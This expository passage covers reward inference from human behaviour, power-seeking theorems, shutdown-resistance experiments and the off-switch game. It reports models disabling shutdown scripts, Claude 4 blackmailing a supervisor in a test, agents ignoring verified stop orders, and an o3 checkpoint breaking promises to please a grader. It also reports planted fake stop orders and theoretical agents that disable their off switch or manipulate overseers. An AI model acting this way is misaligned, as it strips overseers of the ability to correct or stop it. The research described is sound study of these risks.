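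$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

This ambiguity is harmless for an agent that acts in the same environment as the person and uses the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The changes are potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. The Boltzmann and entropy models leave no ambiguity beyond these changes. The optimality model leaves more, because two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently.

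The ambiguity matters when the discount factor or the environment changes. Designers might lower $\gamma$ to 0.4 to make their agent short-sighted. Under the original reward, going out to the garden then has a return of −0.33, so the agent should stay at the desk. Under the shaped reward, going out still has a return of 8.

For a change of environment, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe a grid with a slippery floor. Someone who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work in the same way. Here are two reward functions that nobody could tell apart on this floor:

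| Movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both A and B, since $(-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1$. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. On a firm floor, where every move goes in the intended direction, A rewards going right and B rewards going left. A robot that learned from a person on the slippery floor could therefore do the opposite of what the person wants on a firm floor.

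Watching the same person on both floors would resolve the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes more generally that combining information from several environments reduces ambiguity. However, this works only if the algorithm correctly models how the person chooses.

### The person who eats cake every night

A friend of someone who eats cake every night might say that the person enjoys cake, would like to eat less of it, and has little willpower in the evening. This explanation separates what the person wants from the errors they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an algorithm could infer such an explanation from behaviour alone.

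They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the person's actual policy $\dot\pi$ if $p(R) = \dot\pi$. Three very different pairs fit the cake-eater:

| Reading | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Cake every night | Takes whatever brings the most reward |
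| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Eats cake whatever the reward is |
| Perverse | To avoid cake | Takes whatever brings the least reward |

An agent that accepted the rational reading would give the person cake. One that accepted the perverse reading would take it away, and one that accepted the indifferent reading would have no reason to do anything for the person.

Every reward function $R$ fits every policy $\dot\pi$, because there is always a planner that outputs $\dot\pi$ whatever the reward is. Further observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the algorithm knows what the person would do in every situation. The potential loss is also large. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the agent loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

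Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit their data, does not help here. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so this program cannot be much shorter than the shortest one that describes the policy. Each of the three readings adds only a few instructions to the policy's program, such as "reward whatever the policy does", so all three are among the simplest pairs that fit.

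Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, each of the three readings takes 1,020, and the friend's account takes 1,300 because it has to specify which choices are errors and how large they are. An algorithm that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, as AIXI does, would give each of the three readings $2^{280}$ times the weight of the friend's account. The friend's account also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and the planner reverses every reward. The mirror image needs only two more minus signs, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes it from the original.

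Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true account is more complex than the three readings. They give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's errors would have to include such details. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, though people's judgments about this vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked.

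The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true account is the shortest. The theorem therefore requires a "reasonable" language, in which the simple steps used in the proof have short programs. This is a mild requirement, because the invented language would already have the true account built into it.

### When the model is slightly wrong

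Designers could choose a good behavioural model, but it will never be perfect, so they need to know whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that this is not guaranteed, even if the errors in the discount factor and the environment are small. They had presumed in 2023 that small errors of this kind would still lead to a nearly correct reward.

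They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 if the two are almost unrelated. For the Boltzmann and entropy models, the results are as follows:

| What the algorithm gets slightly wrong | Guaranteed limit on the distance |
|---|---|
| How random the person's choices are ($\beta$ or $\alpha$) | 0, even if the error is large |
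| The discount factor | None below 0.5 |
| How actions change the environment | None below 0.5 |
| The observed policy | None below 1 |

An error in $\beta$ or $\alpha$ is harmless because it does not affect how the inferred reward ranks policies. An error in the discount factor can be much worse. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination for a reward of 1, or go through a halfway point, where the first step gives a reward of $-900$ and the second gives 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.90, the detour is worth $-900 + 0.90 \times 1000 = 0$, so the person goes straight. With an assumed discount factor of 0.91, an algorithm calculates that the detour is worth 10. The true reward function would then predict the detour, so the algorithm rejects it after observing the person go straight.

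If the two amounts were a thousand times larger, the algorithm would misjudge the detour by 10,000, and the person would still make the same choice. A reward function can contain offsetting amounts large enough for this error to outweigh everything else, however close the two discount factors are.

The slippery grid shows how an algorithm with a wrong model of the environment can infer the wrong reward. Someone whose true reward is B tries to go right because diagonal moves give a high reward. An algorithm that models the floor as firm infers that they like moving straight right, when in fact they dislike it. The same error occurs if the floor is firm and the person wrongly believes that it is slippery. The algorithm therefore has to interpret the person's actions using the beliefs they acted on, even if those beliefs were false.

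These parameters are hard to get right. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and behavioural research suggests that people do not discount by a constant factor. But the theorems describe the worst case, so a single badly behaved reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. Designers could exclude rewards with huge offsetting amounts, as long as they did not exclude the true reward. Experiments that Skalse and Abate cite are somewhat more encouraging. They confirm that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but they also show that the errors can shrink as the model gets more accurate.

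### People who are still finding out what they like

The standard models also assume that people already know how to get what they want. But a user of a film service may try many genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

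One version assumes only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks to zero. The observer can then find the best option by always guessing that it is the person's last choice. If the person's total loss after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, the observer's is at most $1 + f(T)$.

The observer can't be sure of learning anything else. Suppose the user watches only thrillers from the first night. They would have no regret whether they liked only thrillers or liked all films equally. If the service ran out of thrillers, the observer would not know what to offer instead.

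The second version assumes that the person's estimates converge on their true preferences and that they choose by the Boltzmann rule. Less attractive films then keep turning up in the record, and their frequencies reveal how much the person likes each kind:

$$R(a) - R(b) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{\text{share of choices that are } a}{\text{share of choices that are } b}.$$

If $\beta = 1$ and a person watches thrillers 70 per cent of the time, comedies 20 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, thrillers are worth about 1.25 more than comedies, and comedies about 0.69 more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error falls towards zero if the person learns quickly enough and has tried every option. The observer must also know $\beta$ and the sum of the rewards, although a wrong sum would only shift all the rewards by the same amount.

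This result extends to tasks with many states, but errors then count for less in states that the person rarely visits. It therefore guarantees little about emergencies, where an agent may most need to know what people want. The work is purely theoretical, and it acknowledges that real people do not follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. It also shows that consistently good choices can reveal less about someone's preferences than choices that include some mistakes.

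### Treating means as ends

People choose many things only because of what they lead to. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook her more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm an agent can do if it confuses these cases.

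The example has three states. An agent in the common state, which is worth 0, can try to leave at each step and succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. It then enters the preparation state, which is worth $-1$. It can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the goal state, which is worth a large amount $M$. From the goal state, it returns to the common state.

Let $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. A full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns $100 - 1 = 99$, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward gives preparation a value of 1 instead of −1, an error of 2 on a scale of 100. Repeating the full round then appears to earn $101/102 \approx 0.99$ per step, while staying in preparation appears to earn 1. The agent therefore prepares forever and never reaches the goal, so its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

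A common way of learning rewards from people can produce such errors. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they judge only what happens in each clip. If they also consider where the clip is heading, they will favour one that ends in preparation over one that ends in the common state. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the algorithm learns each state's long-term value, up to a constant, in place of its reward. In their example, the agent then stays in preparation forever as soon as

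$$M > \frac{1 + \epsilon + \epsilon^2}{1 - \epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ this means any $M$ above about 1.01.

Rewarding an agent at every step it spends in a useful intermediate state gives it a reason to stay there. Potential shaping also attaches value to intermediate states, but it doesn't create this incentive, because the reward added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves.

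The theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever very rewarding states are hard to revisit and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. They also think their formal definition of the confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. A small error of this kind would matter much less where an agent can reach its goal again as easily as it can repeat the preparation.

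### Adding what behaviour leaves out

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to people as well, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions would let an algorithm infer the rest from data.

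One candidate assumption is that people mostly mean what they say about their regrets. If the cake-eater often says in the morning that they wish they had not eaten the cake, an algorithm that makes this assumption can reject all three simple readings. Without the assumption, the statement is just more behaviour to explain, and a perverse planner could produce it as easily as the eating. Learning the behavioural model from data also requires some starting point. According to Skalse and Abate, researchers who tried in 2019 to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps found significant practical difficulties.

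Another suggestion is to use more kinds of evidence. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that people hold many values because they serve more basic ones, so an algorithm could infer some of a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. If it knows that Alice cares about her health and believes that vegetables are good for it, her choice of vegetables is weak evidence that she likes their taste. This directly addresses the confusion between means and ends, but it requires that the algorithm can identify some of the basic values and that people's values are reasonably coherent.

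More evidence helps most when two reward functions fit a person's behaviour equally well, because watching the person in a second environment can rule one out. It helps less when the behavioural model is wrong, because the new evidence may lead the algorithm to the same mistakes as the old.

Language models provide a third reply. Their training text includes advice, apologies, novels and arguments about what people should have done, so it contains many of the normative assumptions that people share. If asked about someone who eats cake every night, a current model would probably give an account close to the friend's. This does not contradict the theorem, because the model relies on what people have written about wants and mistakes, and trusting its answer means assuming that most of those people meant what they wrote. That assumption is mild, so language models probably rule out the perverse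 reading for practical purposes.

Language models do less to solve the problem of small errors. An agent that maximises a language model's estimate of what people want is maximising a proxy reward, and it may find cases where the estimate is wrong. The proxies in Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation experiments were also language models. A model trained on text also inherits people's disagreements about values, and someone has to decide how to settle them.

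### Knowing what people want and being moved by it

An agent can know what people want without wanting it too. Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would do what its designers programmed it to do, which may differ from what they intended. Dewey's formula shows how the two can differ. People are part of the agent's environment, so a capable agent will learn what pleases and horrifies them in order to predict their behavior, which it does through $P(h \mid \pi)$. This knowledge affects the agent's goal only if it counts as evidence in $P(U \mid h)$. Otherwise, the agent could correctly predict that its operators would object to a plan and use that prediction to keep them from finding out about it.

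Making an agent more intelligent therefore improves its knowledge of human values but doesn't necessarily change what it pursues. Similarly, in the experiment on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, the late checkpoint had learned from documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but it usually broke its promise when it believed that its grader rewarded finishing the task.

An accurate description of human values shows that a model has learned about them, but not that they guide its actions. To find that out, testers have to put the model in situations where acting on those values would mean giving up something else it might be pursuing, such as a higher grade.

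## Shutdown resistance and the off-switch game

Ordering an agent to shut down is one way to find out what guides it, because an agent that obeys gives up whatever it could still have achieved. In the diamond grid, an agent shut down after step ten loses ten points, so removing a one-in-ten chance of shutdown is worth one point. In general, if an agent expects a return of $V$ from carrying on and would otherwise face shutdown with probability $q$, it gains $qV$ by preventing the shutdown. It will do so if the steps needed reduce its return by less than $qV$. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises this incentive as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and it arises even if nobody gives the agent a wish to survive.

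Whether a reward-maximiser resists shutdown depends on its reward function. It has no incentive to resist if it expects less reward from running than from being shut down. Suppose the designers subtracted 2 from every reward while the agent runs but still counted shutdown as 0. Each step with a diamond in place would then earn −1, and the agent would have a reason to get itself switched off.

### Counting reward functions

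Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* what share of reward functions favour staying on. Suppose an agent can either let itself be shut down or stay on and settle in one of three other end states: a library, a workshop or a garden. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the end state's reward matters. Assigning the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states gives 24 possible reward functions. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the other 18, or three quarters, favour staying on. With 99 end states besides shutdown, the share would be 99 per cent.

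The general proof works by swapping the rewards of shutdown and the garden in any reward function that makes shutdown best. The garden is then best. Different starting functions give different results, so at least as many reward functions favour the garden as favour shutdown.

For more complicated environments, the theorem requires a symmetry between the long-run outcomes of two actions. Swapping some pairs of states must turn every outcome of the less flexible action into an outcome of the more flexible one, while leaving the agent's remaining options unchanged. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the more flexible action as favour the other. Shutdown usually meets this condition as the less flexible action, because it offers a single outcome that never changes, and almost any other action leads to at least one lasting outcome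 that can be swapped with it.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the best return the agent could get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average is over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state that leads to the library, the workshop and the garden has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the largest of three such numbers.

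Short-sighted agents show less of this tendency. Suppose the agent has to walk down a corridor to reach the three places. If it counts only the next reward, it compares the corridor with shutdown, and it chooses shutdown for half of the reward functions.

The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the result to many non-optimal decision rules, provided that a change of goal can redirect them. Turner has since become more sceptical. In a 2023 note added to an earlier post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he describes the post as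 technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training.

### From useful to catastrophic

Philosophers call a goal *instrumentally convergent* if achieving it would help with a wide range of other goals. The theorem supports the claim that staying on is such a goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that arguments for catastrophe depend on the much stronger claim that agents are likely to pursue the goal, and to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control.

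Money would help with most of what people want, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an artificial agent might find power very useful and still refuse to disempower humanity to get it. Anyone arguing that an agent would disempower humanity has to specify what else it values and how it weighs those things against power.

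Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorem for this purpose. One is that resistance to shutdown matters mainly if the agent is already doing something people need to stop, and the theorem does not show that it would be. An agent that seeks power in the theorem's sense puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, but those goals might be good ones, such as saving the whales.

Another objection concerns a case in which designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine end states and the rest of the world has three, the same counting argument implies that three quarters of reward functions favour Dreamland. Either designers can solve the problem by adding more harmless states, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland much like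 one shutdown state, in which case the number of states is of little use in predicting what the agent will do.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranged rewards describe agents that anyone is likely to build. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values describes a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime. The person does not become more likely to commit a crime just because the list is longer, since their upbringing did not give them random values.

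*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) directs the same reasoning at a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, so its training has no bearing on situations it never met. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either.

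Even the bias towards survival is disputed. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires and found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, but none towards survival. Clark answers that an agent has to keep running to achieve a goal that takes time, whatever a typical goal looks like.

Thorstad's objections succeed against the counting argument, which is not enough by itself to predict how a trained agent will behave. They are weaker against the example of the agent with the magic box and the camera. By assumption, that agent cares only about its reward, so it has no scruples that could outweigh its reason to stay on. The dispute about such agents is whether training produces them.

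Thorstad is fairly optimistic because language models understand morality. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a reward-seeker would probably give the same answer, since a grader would approve of it.

### Telling language models to stop

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive experiment on shutdown, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who work with the research group Palisade. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, for instance by disabling the script.

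Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. The models had a task and no instruction to accept shutdown. When the prompt told them to allow it, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but Grok 4 changed much less:

| Added instruction | Grok 4 resists |
|---|---|
| Allow yourself to be shut down | 72% |
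| Allow it even if it interrupts the current task | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over every other instruction | 2% |

Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure, under which the model complied only if it ran the shutdown command at once. Each version had 1,000 runs:

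| What the model knew | Gemini 2.5 Pro complies |
|---|---|
| Only the task and the shutdown warning | 7% |
| In advance, that it must comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Also that compliance comes before the task, and which command to run | 100% |
| Also that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped | 100% |

The clearest instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. All three models complied fully if the order came after they had finished the maths. Gemini's written reasoning often included the question of whether getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. The team concluded that the models were mostly trying to finish an assigned task under unclear orders, and that the experiment is too ambiguous to measure any wish to survive. The team did not test GPT-5 or Grok 4. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than the team's,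 even in the team's version of the experiment.

One commenter on the post drew a different lesson, arguing that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will resist shutdown to finish a task, even without a separate survival drive. In the commenter's view, the model resisted because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and the clearer prompt only gave it a stronger instruction to allow shutdown. On this view, designers would have to forbid every harmful shortcut separately, and they could not list them all.

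A member of the team replied that if people can set a model's goals in plain language, they can also give it a general rule that takes priority over those goals. A goal that the model brings to every task and that no prompt can override would be frightening. The disagreement is therefore about whether models will still follow written rules as developers train them on longer tasks, and prompts that work on today's models do not settle that question.

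The result of an experiment by Anthropic is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It then threatened to expose the affair. According to a passage from Anthropic quoted by a commenter, most models still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

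Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but not that they would do so when resisting would cause a catastrophe. In the maths experiment, resisting shutdown harmed nobody, and once the instructions asked models to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. These points limit what the experiment shows about extreme cases, but they give only modest reassurance, because no one can safely test an extreme case and a model that behaves well in a harmless test may do so because it is being tested.

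### Stopping agents in the middle of real work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) use recordings of agents at work instead of the artificial maths task. They cut a recording off at some point, insert an order to stop, and let a model continue from there. The recordings come from SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (conversations between developers and coding agents). Seven models each faced six kinds of order at ten points in 50 recordings from each source, for a total of 63,000 tests.

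An agent also has good reason to doubt an order that appears in its input, because an attacker could have planted it. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check the operator's digital signature. With this check, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. In smaller experiments on Terminal-Bench 2, they removed the signature check, and they also planted false stop orders in files that the agent read:

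| Model | Fails to stop, with check | Fails to stop, without check | Stops on a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of what looks like resistance is caution. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine orders when it could not check them, but it also ignored every planted order except one. Gemini obeyed most orders of both kinds, which would make it easy to sabotage.

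Caution does not explain all the failures, because 61 per cent of those on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. When an order to stop mentioned that the budget was running out, Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench Verified, about half of the failures came with no explanation. In most of these the model just issued the next command, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

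The tests measure only whether an agent obeys an order once it is given, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to press the button would get a perfect score. They also cover only goals that a user has assigned, so they don't show how a model would defend a goal of its own. Models may also have recognised the tests. Two other models rated how likely the transcripts were to be evaluations, and the average scores were 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use.

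### The off-switch game

The models in these experiments mostly treated shutdown as an obstacle to a task, but an order to stop is also evidence that the person giving it has seen something wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent can have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is.

The agent is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$, which the human knows but the agent does not. The agent can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

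Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to $U = +10$ and 0.4 to $U = -10$. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If the agent waits, a human who never makes mistakes allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. The agent therefore waits and has no incentive to disable the switch, because the human will use it only when $U$ is negative.

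Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any beliefs about $U$. With a perfectly rational human, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0) \,\big\},$$

which is never negative. In the example, it is the smaller of 6 and 4, which matches the difference between 6 and 2. The advantage is zero only if the agent is sure that the action is not harmful, or sure that it is not beneficial.

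Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6\,(1-e) \times 10 \;-\; 0.4\,e \times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10e,$$

so the agent waits only while $e$ is below 0.4. When it is more confident, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waits if $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | $6 - 10e$ | 0.4 |
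| 90% | 8 | $9 - 10e$ | 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | $9.9 - 10e$ | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | $9.99 - 10e$ | 0.001 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent defers only if it expects the human to be wrong less often than it would be. An agent that is completely certain defers only to a human who never errs. Refusing to defer can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

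Whether an agent defers depends on the stakes as well as its confidence. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure of a gain of 10 but sees a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000. Acting is then worth −0.1, while waiting for a human who errs with probability $e$ is worth $9.9 - 19.9e$, so the agent defers to anyone who is right slightly more than half the time. Thorstad similarly argues that if people urgently ask an agent to stop, an agent that cares about the outcome should take the possibility of disaster more seriously and may prefer to shut down.

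People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann model for this, so the human allows the action with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ now means more mistakes. For $\beta = 5$, this person errs 45 per cent of the time when one point is at stake and 12 per cent of the time when ten points are. If the agent's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

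$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. Uncertainty and a responsive human favour waiting, while a strong expectation in either direction counts against it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these assumptions about the distributions and shows that the agent's choice always depends on just five statistics.

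### When the agent stops deferring

Designers cannot simply make the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that knows little about what people want is bad at choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions available. Waiting must also reduce the payoff very little. An agent that is 99 per cent sure gains only 0.1 by consulting a perfect human, so it has no reason to ask if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.1.

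A programming error can remove an agent's incentive to obey a shutdown order. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the agent considers both equally likely. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so the faulty agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human says about $\theta$ could change the agent's choice, and it sees no benefit in obeying an order to shut down.

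The human loses 50 whenever the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, which happens 5 per cent of the time. This alone produces an average loss of 2.5, and the human can never gain more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever instructions they give. The original proof does not apply because it assumes that the agent starts with the right model of what people might want. As Carey points out, people need a shutdown button most when their other precautions have failed, and a wrong model is one such failure. If the agent instead has a built-in rule to obey shutdown orders, the human can gain 0.9 on average. But the faulty agent will avoid any situation in which the button works, if it can.

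The agent may also know things that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has a program for deleting files. The program works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the program suits, and only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

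| User's system | Program for old system | Program for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user must decide without knowing which program the assistant has. On the old system, running the program is worth −1 on average, so the user says no. On the new system, it is worth 2 on average, so the user says yes. The average payoff is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, because the user then knows which program a question refers to. This raises the average to $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4$.

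The assistant here bypasses a perfectly rational user whose interests it fully shares. The user would approve of the policy, but someone who saw only the assistant's actions might not be able to tell it from an agent that bypasses people for its own ends. If the assistant could also tell the user which program it had, it could always ask, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and never needs to defer if the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or allowing some limited communication can make the AI defer less often. These changes never lower the pair's expected payoff, but designers who make them to keep the AI asking could find that it asks less.

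The agent must also treat the human's choice as evidence of their preferences. If it thinks the human presses the button at random half the time, waiting is worth 1 in the original example and acting is worth 2, so the agent avoids the switch as it would any random hazard. To interpret the human's choice correctly, it needs a sound model of how people's choices reflect their preferences. Thorstad cites the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) as a critic of the idea that uncertainty about human preferences solves the shutdown problem.

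Even an agent that starts out uncertain may not stay uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the robot in the original game never learns the human's preferences, and models the human's messages as information about them. Learning makes the agent more useful, but also more confident in its own judgement. After enough evidence, it may be 99.9 per cent sure of that judgement, and it will then ignore anyone it expects to be wrong more than once in a thousand decisions.

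Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that if the human is not the only source of information, the agent could disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. Suppose the agent in the first example could learn the value of $U$ from another source without losing any utility. Disabling the switch would then be worth 6, while waiting for the human would be worth $6 - 10e$, so the agent would prefer to disable the switch if the human ever made mistakes.

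If the agent has learned people's real preferences, this does little harm, because it will do what they want anyway. It is dangerous when the agent has become confident of something false, because the agent will then interpret the human's objections as mistakes.

Clark argues that even a correct and benevolent goal may not stop an agent from undermining its off switch once the agent regards that goal as settled. Such an agent would not harm the population whose welfare it promotes, but it might manipulate the few people who can overrule it. Suppose ten people out of ten million can do so, and manipulating them destroys as much welfare as ten people enjoy. Total welfare then falls by a millionth, and the agent gains by the manipulation if the expected loss from being overruled is larger. Clark's calculation assumes that the agent adds up everyone's welfare, that the manipulation harms nobody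 else, and that the agent sees no benefit in being overruled. An agent that knew exactly what people wanted, but expected to make mistakes in carrying it out, would still have a reason to let people overrule it when they caught those mistakes.

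## Designing agents that accept correction

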